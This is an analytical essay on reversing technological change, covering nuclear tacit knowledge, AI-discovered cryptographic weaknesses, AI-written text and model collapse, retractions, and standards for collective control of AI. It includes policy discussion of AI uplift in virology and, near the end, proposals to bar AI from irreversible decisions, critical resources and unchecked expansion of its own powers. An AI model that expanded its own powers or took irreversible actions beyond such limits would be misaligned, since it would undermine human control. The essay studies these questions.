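MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the world would in a qualified sense have uninvented nuclear weapons. They distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and copy, from tacit knowledge, which nobody has written down and perhaps nobody could (Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definitions). Although nuclear physics textbooks would survive disarmament, tacit knowledge would be lost when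 the last people who had it died, and a country that wanted bombs again would have to go through something like the original invention.

Much of their evidence comes from how badly physicists underestimated the work needed to build the first bomb. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would lead the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that about six people could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of around 3,000, according to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. The staff had to learn how to shape plutonium, cast high explosive without cracks or bubbles, and set it off at every point at almost the same moment.

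Written instructions didn't save other countries much time. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet physicists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it (Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*). But the Soviet Union also had to build a plutonium industry in a country wrecked by war, so it is hard to say how much of the delay came from missing know-how.

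The Livermore laboratory in California is a better test, because it had all of Los Alamos's written knowledge and none of the wartime shortages. Its first two bombs failed, and Dennis recounts in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that one didn't knock down the tower it stood on. But Livermore's designers were trying new materials and techniques, which would have been risky for anyone.

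Nuclear weapons design still requires experienced designers, even with computers. The designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed said that their computer programs left out important physics, and they considered a prediction good if it came within 25% of the measured yield. Dennis estimates that the American laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a capable designer, and that the country had only about 50 such designers even at the height of the Cold War.

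A later case suggests that a weapons programme can lose know-how unintentionally. In the 2000s American engineers needed more of a secret material, code-named Fogbank, to refurbish an old warhead. The government had kept few records of how to make it, and most of the people who had made it had left. Engineers rebuilt the process, but the product was wrong. They eventually found that the material needed an impurity that had been in the original ingredients but was removed by modern cleaning. The original workers hadn't known that the impurity mattered, so they couldn't have passed this on. The United States did recover the process, for about $69 million.

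### Three physicists and a library

The Livermore laboratory's Nth Country Experiment seems to suggest the opposite. In the experiment, which began in 1964, the laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons design to design a bomb from unclassified sources. The aim, according to documents quoted in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, was to find out whether such a group "could produce a credible weapon design". By 1967 they had a design for a plutonium bomb that the laboratory's experts apparently thought would work.

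The exercise shows that a few competent people can work out the design of a bomb from a library. It is much weaker evidence that they could build one. The physicists never cast any explosive or machined any plutonium. They described each test on paper, and experienced designers told them what the result would have been. A real beginner would have had to build the equipment, run the test and work out what had gone wrong, and those steps require most of the tacit knowledge.

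In *Repairing credibility* (2012), the Los Alamos sociologist Benjamin Sims and Christopher Henke described how the American nuclear weapons laboratories reorganised their work after the country's last nuclear test in 1992. Designers could no longer check their judgement against explosions, so the laboratories relied more on simulation and on experiments that stopped short of a nuclear blast. Weapons knowledge can therefore change form, as well as being passed on or lost. Counting retiring designers may exaggerate the loss if the institution still has money and a reason to preserve what they knew.

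Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme, but will make it slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that people willing to take shortcuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly. Their argument still holds in a weaker form. Disarmament could extend the time needed to return to nuclear weapons from weeks to years, which would give other countries time to notice and respond.

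Losing weapons designers would be only part of nuclear disarmament. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats disarmament as dismantling a whole system of materials, skills, institutions and beliefs about what the weapons are for. A state that let its designers retire but kept its plutonium and its belief in deterrence could hire new designers.

### Is the know-how for building AI easier to write down?

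Researchers publish AI methods in papers, and the programs that carry them out are text that anyone can copy. Someone with a description of a bomb still has to build it, whereas anyone with a model's weights can use them without understanding the research behind them.

Dennis describes a similar change in biology. The polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying DNA, once worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands". Manufacturers then built that skill into machines that laboratories can now buy. Users still need training, but on the machine rather than on the reaction. If every early PCR technician lost their skill today, it would hardly affect anyone's ability to copy DNA.

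Training a large model still involves know-how that papers tend to leave out. When Meta trained its OPT model in 2021 and 2022, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts in two months, and engineers had to decide from experience when to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model and change the settings. Meta published their logbook, which recorded some of that experience. Making the chips seems to depend far more on practice. TSMC brought hundreds of experienced workers from Taiwan to get its first factory in Arizona running, although it already had the instructions.

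If governments wanted people to lose the ability to build advanced AI, they would probably have more success targeting chip-making than software. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild a dismantled chip industry.

AI may also weaken the argument that knowledge of nuclear weapons and other dangerous technologies can be withdrawn, because it can supply some of the knowledge that people used to need a teacher to learn. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), by Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, asks practical questions about laboratory work that are hard to answer from published sources. Expert virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's 2025 model o3 scored 43.8%.

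Beginners who can get answers from a model may still be unable to do the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 beginners attempted a series of laboratory tasks with either AI models or only the internet. Only 5.2% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. The models are now well out of date, so the trial is a poor guide to what a beginner could do with current ones. But it does suggest that beginners get stuck on things they can't describe well enough to ask about.

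If AI becomes good at teaching practical skills, it would be easier for a profession to recover after losing its experts, and easier for the world to rebuild a weapon it had given up. A society may want surgeons to be able to relearn how to operate without AI, but not want anyone to be able to rebuild nuclear weapons. It is unclear how it could make the first easier without also making the second easier, except by restricting what AI will teach. Recovery that depends on an AI teacher is also unavailable to people trying to do without AI.

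### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Much of the internet's encryption relies on mathematical problems that, as far as anyone knows, would take a computer too long to solve to be practical. If somebody finds a faster method, the encryption becomes weaker everywhere at once.

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses of this sort while testing unreleased AI models. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said they had promptly told the US government. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers.

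Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and it too saw no immediate threat, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies have not broken the encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

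Anthropic had been much more open in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them put nobody's data at risk. The December discoveries concern algorithms that people rely on now.

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects government secrets, wants tighter control of AI-powered cryptography research. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused such work at its request, according to sources cited in *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report published by Geo News. VandeHei says it is unclear whether all the companies paused work. The NSA is also considering rules that would require security clearances for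 sensitive work and let the agency see significant findings first. Nobody outside the agency seems to know whether these rules would be binding or who would enforce them.

Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. A Turing Award winner who helped found modern cryptography, she argues that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few AI companies. If the careful researchers stop looking, others may find the same weakness and tell no one. (She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though the argument doesn't depend on that.)

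The December case supports her, because two companies independently found weaknesses within months of each other. They may not have found the same ones, and both are American companies with similar models and enormous resources. But a source in the Reuters report cited estimates that put China's models only 90 days behind. The same source said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, or about two-thirds of such a lead. The announcement also helps anyone searching, since they now know there is something to find.

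Some secrets in cryptography have lasted much longer than others. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out what is essentially the RSA method of encryption. GCHQ kept it secret, but three researchers at MIT published the same idea in 1977. Around 1974 IBM discovered a powerful way of attacking ciphers, now known as differential cryptanalysis, and kept it secret at the NSA's request. Outside researchers didn't publish it until about 1990, long after IBM had strengthened its own cipher against the attack.

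### What secrecy buys

Secrecy can delay an attack while people replace the vulnerable algorithms, but it can't remove the weakness or make those who know about it forget. Its value therefore depends on how quickly the algorithms are replaced. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that Google's target is 2029 and that the US government has brought its deadline forward from 2035 to 2030. If another developer found the weaknesses 90 days after the announcement, none of these target dates would have arrived.

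Replacing an algorithm also protects only what people send afterwards. The NSA's advisory, which Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes, warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt once they can. A rule associated with the cryptographer Michele Mosca shows which data are at risk:

years of exposure = years the data must stay private + years until the algorithm is replaced − years until someone can break it

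Suppose a clinic's records must stay private for 50 years, the clinic needs three years to replace its encryption, and an attacker who has copied its traffic will be able to break the old algorithm in ten years. The last record sent under the old algorithm would then be exposed for 50 + 3 − 10, or 43 years. If secrecy delayed the attacker by another five years, exposure would fall to 38 years. A payment card that expires in four years would be safe, because it would expire before the attacker could break the algorithm. With or without that delay, the clinic can't do anything about copies that someone else already has.

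The replacement may not be permanent either. In separate papers published on 30 November, Anthropic described a new attack on some of the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. Goldwasser says the attack would need quantum computing on an astronomical scale, and the company said in its statement that it is unrelated to the withheld weaknesses. Otto nevertheless reports that Anthropic is "somewhat less confident" in the standards over the long run. Organisations would be wise to make their new algorithms easy to replace as well.

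### How much of the record does AI now write?

The public record, meaning the published text, pictures and data that people use to find out what happened and what others know, is at risk of becoming less useful for that purpose. Since ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022, AI has produced a large and growing share of it.

Graphite, a marketing company, ran a detector on 65,000 English-language articles published online between January 2020 and May 2025. By late 2024 about half of new articles were mostly AI-written, and the share then levelled off. But 86% of the articles in Google's search results were human-written. Detectors make mistakes, and marketing articles made up much of the sample, so the result doesn't mean that AI writes half of what people read.

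Researchers estimate how many scientific papers were written with the help of a language model by looking for sudden changes in vocabulary across thousands of papers, such as the rise of "delves". *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak et al., 2025) estimated that at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024 had gone through a language model. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang et al., 2025) put the share as high as 22% in computer science by September 2024, but at no more than 9% in mathematics and the Nature journals. These methods can't identify which particular papers used a model, and authors have since learned to avoid the telltale words. The figures predate the models of 2026, so the current shares are probably higher.

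Unchecked AI additions damage the scientific record, but using AI to correct a paper's English does not, and may make the record clearer. One such addition is "vegetative electron microscopy", a meaningless phrase that Snoswell and colleagues traced in 2025 to papers from the 1950s, where digitisation had joined words from neighbouring columns, and to a likely translation error in later Iranian papers. Language models learned the phrase, and it has appeared in about 20 papers. Correcting the scans would not remove it from those papers or from models that have already learned it.

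### Model collapse

AI-written text can also degrade the AI models that learn from it. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on human-written text, trained the next model on its output, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church-building produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

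When each model learns only from the previous model's output, rare facts disappear first. If a fact appears in one of every 1,000 documents and a model produces 1,000 documents at random to train its successor, the chance that none contains the fact is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. If none does, the next model can't learn the fact, and neither can later models. Common facts survive much longer, so the output may look normal for a while.

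The experiment discarded most of the human text after the first generation, which no sensible developer would do. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, kept the original data and added each generation's output to it. In a simple mathematical model, if new data replace the old each time, the error from noise grows in proportion to the number of generations, reaching 100 times its starting value after 100 generations. If the data accumulate, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times its starting value. Their experiments with language and image models also showed no collapse when data accumulated.

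*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) found that in some mathematical settings even one synthetic example in 1,000 can stop a model from improving as its training data grow. But developers now improve models by training them on AI-written proofs and programs that a computer has checked. Synthetic text seems to do most harm when nobody filters it and it replaces the original text. Keeping the original text is therefore a cheap precaution, and people need it for their own purposes anyway.

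### Archives from before late 2022

Collectors sometimes compare text from before ChatGPT with low-background steel. Nuclear tests put radioactive dust into the air, and the dust got into newly made steel, so builders of sensitive instruments salvaged metal from ships sunk before 1945. The programmer John Graham-Cumming borrowed the name for a website listing collections from before ChatGPT, including a copy of Wikipedia from August 2022 and the code that GitHub stored in an Arctic mine in 2020. The Internet Archive has saved far more, with over a trillion dated web pages by late 2025.

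Such collections let people check whether a quotation, a photograph or a definition existed before AI could easily have made it up. Developers can train models on them, and linguists can use them to study how people wrote. The old web was already full of spam and machine translation, so the collections aren't a purely human record. They also contain little of what people never put online, and they become more out of date every year.

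The comparison with steel fails in one respect. Background radiation fell after countries stopped testing nuclear bombs in the air, and ordinary new steel is now clean enough for most instruments. AI-written text doesn't decay, so if everyone stopped using AI tomorrow, the unlabelled text of the last four years would still be there.

The archives need protection too. The Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 38% of web pages from 2013 were no longer accessible ten years later. A page that nobody copied is gone for good. In 2025 Reddit began blocking the Internet Archive from most of its site because AI companies were taking Reddit's data from the archive. The block left a gap in a record that historians may need.

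### What remains after a correction

Labels and archives help people find out where a claim came from, but they don't undo the effects it has already had. In one experiment, Johnson and Seifert (1994) told people about a warehouse fire and mentioned oil paint and gas cylinders in a cupboard, then later said the cupboard had been empty. People remembered the correction but still blamed the paint and gas for the smoke. They did so less when the correction came with evidence of another cause, such as arson.

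Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrections removed most, but not quite all, of the influence of misinformation. An older fear that corrections strengthen belief in a falsehood has mostly not held up. But participants in these experiments are paying attention and see a single claim corrected within minutes. Outside the laboratory, many people who see a false claim never see the correction. For the users of X whose attitudes shifted under an algorithmic feed, there was no particular claim to correct.

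Journals can formally withdraw a scientific claim by retracting the paper, but this doesn't work very well. Hsiao and Schneider (2021), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, looked at 13,252 passages in biomedical papers that cited a paper after its retraction. Only 5.4% acknowledged the retraction. Some of the rest may have cited the paper for something harmless, but readers had no warning.

A bad paper can also distort the reviews that include it and the guidelines that rely on those reviews. Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, found 3,902 meta-analyses that included retracted trials and recalculated them without those trials. The direction of the combined result changed in 8.4% of them, and its statistical significance in 16.0%. Some of the distorted reviews had already influenced guidelines for doctors. Xu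 and colleagues could redo the calculations because meta-analyses list the studies they use. An AI model's weights contain no such list, so nobody can simply subtract a retracted paper from them.

Thelwall and colleagues (2025) asked an OpenAI model to assess 217 papers 30 times each. Journals had retracted the papers, or the papers had other serious problems, but none of the model's 6,510 reports mentioned the retractions or problems. A current model that looks up each paper in a retraction database should do much better, provided that somebody keeps the database complete.

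### Which losses have a remedy?

Labels could make the future record easier to use. Content Credentials, a standard backed by camera makers and software companies, attaches a signed history to a picture or document. Some developers also add statistical watermarks to AI-written text. Paraphrasing can remove a watermark, and someone running an open-weight model can leave it out, so a missing label doesn't prove that a person made the work. Even a valid label shows only where a file came from, not whether its contents are true.

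Signed histories also depend on cryptography. Tsai reports that Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed on the secret discoveries and advised people to assume that they affect anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Many digital signatures use one or the other. If someone learned to forge them, a newly invented document could carry a convincing signature from 2020. Archives can guard against this by re-signing and dating their old files with a stronger algorithm. They must do this before forgery becomes possible, because afterwards nobody could tell which old signatures were real.

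| What people have lost | Partial remedy | What stays lost |
|---|---|---|
| The secrecy of a mathematical weakness | Replace the algorithms | The privacy of messages that others have copied and can later decrypt |
| Confidence that a person wrote a text | Dated archives for older text, labels for new text | The origin of most unlabelled text published since late 2022 |
| An accurate belief | A prompt correction that explains what really happened | Decisions people made while they believed the false claim |
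| Reliable research | Retract the paper and recalculate what used it | Treatment that patients have already received |
| A page or a skill that nobody recorded | Look for private copies or surviving practitioners | Everything, if there are none |

These remedies need different institutions, and most of those have to be in place before the damage. A library can restore a deleted page only if someone saved a copy while it was online, which costs almost nothing. Similarly, a medical reviewer can remove a bad trial only if earlier reviewers listed their sources.

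## Which kinds of reversal does collective control need?

No society can prepare to undo everything. Saving a web page costs almost nothing, but keeping caseworkers in practice or a second supplier ready costs money every year. Which reversals are worth paying for depends on what people need for collective control, meaning the ability to work together and through institutions to set and change the goals that shape their future.

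At least three standards for collective control are plausible. Under a return standard, people have control only if they could go back to living without the AI. Under a steering standard, they need only be able to stop a system, replace it and choose new goals. Under a resilience standard, they need institutions that can absorb the harm AI does, even if nobody can undo the cause.

### Returning to life without AI

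The return standard is more reasonable than it may sound. Essential services such as hospitals, courts and the power supply would have to be able to run without AI for as long as necessary, even if more slowly. The standard doesn't require everyone to give up AI or to remember how to do every old job.

A society that met this standard could respond to a fault before anyone understood it. If all the leading models turned out to share a dangerous flaw, people could switch them off and look for the cause afterwards. They would also get better terms from AI companies, because the companies would know their customers could leave.

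But meeting the standard everywhere would be very expensive. The hypothetical benefits agency would have to pay all 400 of its caseworkers to stay in practice, at ten times the cost of paying 40. Holding on to old methods can also cause deaths. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) warn against making the status quo a goal in itself, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

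People also depend on older technologies without having lost control of them. By common estimates, nearly half of the world's population eats food grown with synthetic nitrogen fertiliser. Giving it up quickly would cause a famine, but governments can close a polluting factory, buy from another producer or limit how much farmers use. So people can have considerable control over something they can't give up. AI is a harder case because people also use it to make decisions, including decisions about AI.

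### Stopping, substituting and choosing new goals

The steering standard follows from Chin and colleagues' definition of control as setting and achieving goals. They list four requirements for control, and restoring the past is not among them.

People must be able to set goals and change them. Some goals serve higher ones, and giving up a lower goal can save a higher one. A tourist stuck in traffic on the way to the airport can try another route, book a later flight or postpone the trip, but one who insists on the original route may lose the whole holiday. Similarly, a government that wants to pay benefits accurately may have to give up its goal of deciding every claim within a day.

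People also need a working control loop, in which they notice what is happening, decide what to do and then do it. Chin and colleagues cite the ozone layer as a case where humanity did this. Scientists detected that it was thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), and the ozone layer began to recover.

But a loop can exist formally without working in practice. In May 2026 Starbucks in South Korea advertised a "tank" tumbler on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that many people took as mockery of the country's democracy movement. According to the company's investigation, an AI tool had produced the slogan. Seven people reportedly took part in a four-stage approval process. Some signed without opening the attachments, and somebody added the slogan later without submitting it for approval.

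The third requirement is "requisite variety", a term from cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. A system has requisite variety when it has enough different responses, and they are strong and fast enough for the problems that arise. A heating system that copes with a normal winter may be too weak for a blizzard. An agency that can only leave its AI on or turn it off has too few responses if the AI makes mistakes on just one kind of claim. Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. A ministry may have a second supplier under contract, but this adds no control if its managers would never dare to switch.

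Finally, the goals of the people and organisations involved have to fit together well enough. A delivery company doesn't need to steer its trucks as long as its drivers want to arrive on time. If an agency rewards its managers only for cutting costs, they have a reason not to look for mistakes in a cheap AI system.

Chin and colleagues suggest that organisations treat AI rather like an employee. Managers would give it more responsibility in small steps, demote it if it did worse than whatever it had replaced, and keep a fallback plan. These steps are easy to reverse because the people who used to do the work are probably still nearby when one goes wrong.

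Chin and colleagues' definition covers only goals that people could plausibly achieve, and what counts as plausible depends on the context and on the judgment of whoever sets the goal. People could therefore appear to be in control merely because they had stopped wanting anything that powerful companies would refuse them. Chin and colleagues do count it as a failure when worse goals displace better ones, but an outsider may find it hard to tell whether people have changed their minds or given up. A stricter test would be whether people can still choose and achieve a goal that the AI's owners oppose.

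### Absorbing the harm

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, who launched the research organisation STABL in November 2026, call resilience "the most neglected component" of society's defences against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to stay widely available. If they are right, people will have to live with models that nobody can recall. Resilience can still help, because a hospital with good backups can recover from a cyberattack without identifying or deleting the model the attackers used.

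Kapoor and colleagues also think institutions will have some time to adapt, because the speed of human and organisational change limits how fast AI transforms a society. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI with electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They see existing institutions as a source of stability but think they need serious reform. They also want many kinds of defence, including work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

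Two days after the STABL announcement, Gabe and Shimi (2026) raised a direct objection in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*. They argue that society can no longer consistently absorb technological shocks. They say each new technology brings a period when people don't yet know how to handle its harmful uses, which are easier to find than beneficial ones because destroying is easier than building. Their examples include social media and industrially engineered junk food.

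These examples show that absorbing a shock can take decades, but they were selected from the failures. Americans have cut road deaths per mile driven by more than 90% since the 1920s through better cars, roads, laws and hospitals. That took most of a century, though, and cars in the 1920s weren't improving every few months, as AI is now.

Resilience is still mostly a goal. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that AI is becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States faster than people are learning to guard against the risks. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey of technology experts, *Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure* (2026), most respondents wanted an "institutions-first" effort to build resilience. Their agreement suggests that the need is widely felt, but not that such an effort would work.

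### An agency and an economy

Suppose the benefits agency's AI gets 2% of its decisions wrong, or about 8,000 a year. If the agency meets the return standard, its caseworkers can take over at once, but it has been paying hundreds of them to be ready for a fault that affects one claim in 50. If it meets the steering standard, its auditors notice the errors, and the agency sends the affected kinds of claim to its 40 caseworkers or to another system and corrects the wrong decisions. Resilience measures such as emergency payments can stop a family from losing its home in the meantime, but if the agency only absorbs the harm, its AI will make about 8,000 more mistakes next year.

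This agency needs only the ability to steer and some resilience to protect claimants while it acts. An economy in which people have little bargaining power is a much harder case.

Suppose that AI does nearly all the work, a few companies own it, and wages are a small part of national income. Every system works as intended, elections continue, and any customer can change supplier. This economy meets the steering standard only if the standard is read carelessly, as requiring just that each customer can stop, substitute and choose again.

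Collective control looks worse when we apply the four requirements to the population as a whole. Voters can still set a goal, such as a larger share of the country's income, and can see that they aren't getting it. But if the companies refuse, voters may lack requisite variety, meaning they have too few ways to respond, because a strike has little force when nobody needs the strikers. Officials who rely on the companies for revenue may not share the voters' goal, so the requirement that goals fit together may also fail. Both problems can arise even if no machine is faulty.

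The return standard is of limited help here. If people could still farm, build and nurse without AI, they might survive without the companies, but they would have no influence over most of the economy because the companies wouldn't need them. They would also need land and materials, which might belong to someone else.

Resilience could keep everyone fed and healthy, perhaps through a guaranteed income. But people who depended on an income they couldn't defend would not be in control, even if they were comfortable. Kapoor and colleagues could reply that such an economy is a long way off and that reformed institutions would change its course. They may be right about the timing, but their reply still depends on an institution having the power to act when the time comes.

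The steering standard therefore seems the best of the three, provided it applies to people collectively and not just to each customer. It identifies what is wrong in both cases without requiring everyone to be ready to live as they did before AI.

### Reversal for one and reversal for all

Chin and colleagues emphasise that whether someone is in control depends on who they are and on the level of the decision. Someone who has control at one level may lack it at another. For example, the agency can switch off its AI, which a claimant can't do, but parliament, not the agency, can decide whether the country uses AI in its benefits system.

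One customer can usually switch AI suppliers, much as the Pentagon did when it replaced Claude. But Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that by late 2025 three companies held 88% of the market among businesses that connect their own software to language models. If regulators had found a serious fault in all three companies' models, the remaining suppliers, with 12% of the market, would have had to grow more than eightfold to serve everyone. They might have rented the computers that the three companies no longer needed. If their own models had the same fault, though, customers would have had no other supplier to switch to.

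One agency that regrets automating can hire caseworkers from its neighbours, but if every agency tries this at once, they all compete for the same few caseworkers.

Chin and colleagues point out that having many different institutions has made civilisation more resilient, because they tend to fail for unrelated reasons. They suggest placing heavier obligations on more important AI companies, as regulators already do with the largest banks. Banks in higher categories have to hold more capital, and regulators have left the top category empty to deter banks from growing into it.

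Some other changes can be reversed collectively but not individually. In a hypothetical market, ten firms use AI and each has sales of $100 million a year. A firm that gives up AI while its nine rivals keep using it loses 15% of its sales to them. The loss is proportional to the number of rivals still using AI, so it falls to zero if all ten firms give it up.

| Rivals that have given up AI | This firm's sales if it gives up AI | This firm's sales if it keeps AI |
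|---|---|---|
| 0 | $85 million | $100 million |
| 3 | $90 million | $105 million |
| 6 | $95 million | $110 million |
| 9 | $100 million | $115 million |

Each of the ten firms sells $15 million more by keeping AI, whatever its rivals do. But total sales are $1 billion whether all ten keep it or all ten give it up. If the owners would prefer a market without AI, perhaps because it costs them money and trouble, none of them can bring that about alone. Every firm is free to give up AI but none will, so asking whether each is free to do so would miss the problem.

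An agreement among the ten firms to stop using AI would be unstable, because the first firm to resume would gain $15 million in sales. If a fifth of that is profit, the firm makes an extra $3 million. If inspectors catch one violation in three, the fine has to exceed $9 million to make cheating unprofitable. A national agreement may not be enough, because an eleventh firm abroad that keeps using AI would take sales from all ten.

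Competition law may forbid the firms from agreeing among themselves. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. A joint reversal usually needs a government to order or at least permit it.

Other joint reversals need much less enforcement. In 1886, railway companies across the American South moved one rail inwards by three inches on about 11,500 miles of track, almost all of it within two days, to match the rest of the country. A company that changed alone could not have exchanged trains with its neighbours, but once all the companies had changed, none had a reason to change back. Some uses of AI may be like this, such as a shared format for documents that only AI can read. Governments could reverse these just by setting a date for everyone to switch.

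### Making a reversal last

A society that has undone a change also has to keep it undone. Ritchie studies this problem in nuclear disarmament, asking what would stop a disarmed country from rearming. He calls disarmament more irreversible the harder it is to rearm, so in his work irreversibility is desirable. How irreversible disarmament is depends on a state's capacity to rearm (its materials, expertise, infrastructure and other resources) and its political will to do so.

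Ritchie describes a scale, from an earlier study by Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, that ranks disarmament by how costly and difficult rearming would be. At one end, a state takes its warheads apart but keeps the components. At the other, it abandons both the weapons and the means of producing them. A comparable scale for AI would run from switching off a model but keeping its weights, through deleting the weights, to dismantling the chips and the factories that make them.

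No position on this scale guarantees that a state will stay disarmed. Ritchie accepts that a state determined to rebuild its weapons, whatever the time and cost, could probably do so. He therefore adopts a distinction between "adequate" irreversibility, which states can increase step by step, and "total" irreversibility, which they can never reach. People who demand total irreversibility may conclude that disarmament is pointless, even though a partial obstacle to rebuilding might be enough for other countries.

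Ritchie gives no formula for what is adequate, but a reasonable test is whether rebuilding would take longer than others need to notice and respond. Suppose a country could rebuild a banned AI project in 18 months, inspectors visit once a year, and other countries need nine months to respond. If the country starts just after a visit, it has up to 21 months before others act, which is enough to finish. With visits every six months, others could act within 15 months, three months before the project was finished.

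Nuclear weapons programmes also need constant upkeep. Governments have to fund them, train recruits and refurbish warheads, so a programme that nobody supports gradually decays. Companies that train leading AI models likewise depend on staff, money and new chips. But copies of a model's weights need hardly any upkeep, so a ban on using existing models might be as hard to enforce in its tenth year as in its first.

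The CFC ban shows why enforcement has to continue when many people still know how to make a banned product. Countries were supposed to stop producing CFC-11, one of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, by 2010. In 2018, Montzka and colleagues reported that air measurements showed emissions had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again. Scientists could detect this violation from thousands of miles away, but nobody can detect a person running a small AI model in the same way.

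Making a reversal last can make it harder to choose new goals later. If a country bans AI from benefit decisions and a far better system appears ten years later, the country should be able to lift the ban. A good rule would make it hard for one firm or country to break a halt in secret, but possible for everyone to end it openly. Regular votes on whether to continue the halt would provide a way to end it without weakening inspections.

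### Will people push back in time?

How much people should prepare also depends on how likely they are to resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual-disempowerment scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for treating people almost as onlookers. He argues that the scenarios include feedback that worsens the problem but omit feedback that would slow it, such as protest, strikes and new laws.

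The scenarios also tend to assume that AI will spread in much the same way everywhere. Jedlička expects the United States, the European Union and China to take different paths because their laws, economies and political systems differ. He thinks that expecting powerful AI could itself cause enough upheaval to change how people develop it, an effect he calls "social singularity". If so, predicting disempowerment might help prevent it.

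Jedlička's historical evidence is mixed. Luddite textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s, but he concedes that such revolts often had only short-lived direct effects. American screenwriters did better in 2023, when a strike won them limits on how studios could use AI. They had leverage because the studios still needed writers, and AI could remove that need. Kulveit and colleagues mention revolt only briefly and assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain it.

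Resistance may meet organised opposition too. Jedlička expects that people whose jobs depend on AI will defend it, as will some who have grown attached to AI companions. He acknowledges that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order for decades, that early choices can become very hard to undo, and that people might lose control permanently. Earlier escapes from technological traps don't prove that societies will escape this one, because cases that ended in extinction left no one to describe them.

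Even so, his criticism makes uniform, worldwide disempowerment seem less likely. If some countries adopt AI more slowly, they may keep teachers and working institutions that others lose. A country that has automated too much could then borrow experts from them, so it wouldn't need the ability to restore every profession by itself. This weakens the case for the return standard.

Jedlička's argument doesn't weaken the case for being able to stop and substitute. In Ritchie's terms, it gives reasons to expect the intent to reverse course, but intent achieves little without capacity. Public anger could appear suddenly in 2035, when the law requires AI decisions, no caseworkers remain and every firm is waiting for the others to move. Protesters can't train an endoscopist or write a new court procedure in a week. Because uprisings are hard to predict, people would have to prepare staff and procedures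 before they knew whether they would want them.

### Decisions to keep away from AI

A society may not need the ability to undo a mistake if it can prevent it. In *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, Shu and Wei (2026) propose three limits on what AI systems may do. AI would have no authority over decisions that are very hard to reverse, such as using military force or shutting down critical infrastructure. It would have no direct control of critical resources such as weapons, energy supplies and large computing clusters. It could also expand its own powers only slowly without outside approval.

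A simple formula explains why Shu and Wei worry even about very reliable systems. If each action has a probability *p* of causing an irreversible loss and a system takes *N* independent actions, then:

chance of at least one irreversible loss = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

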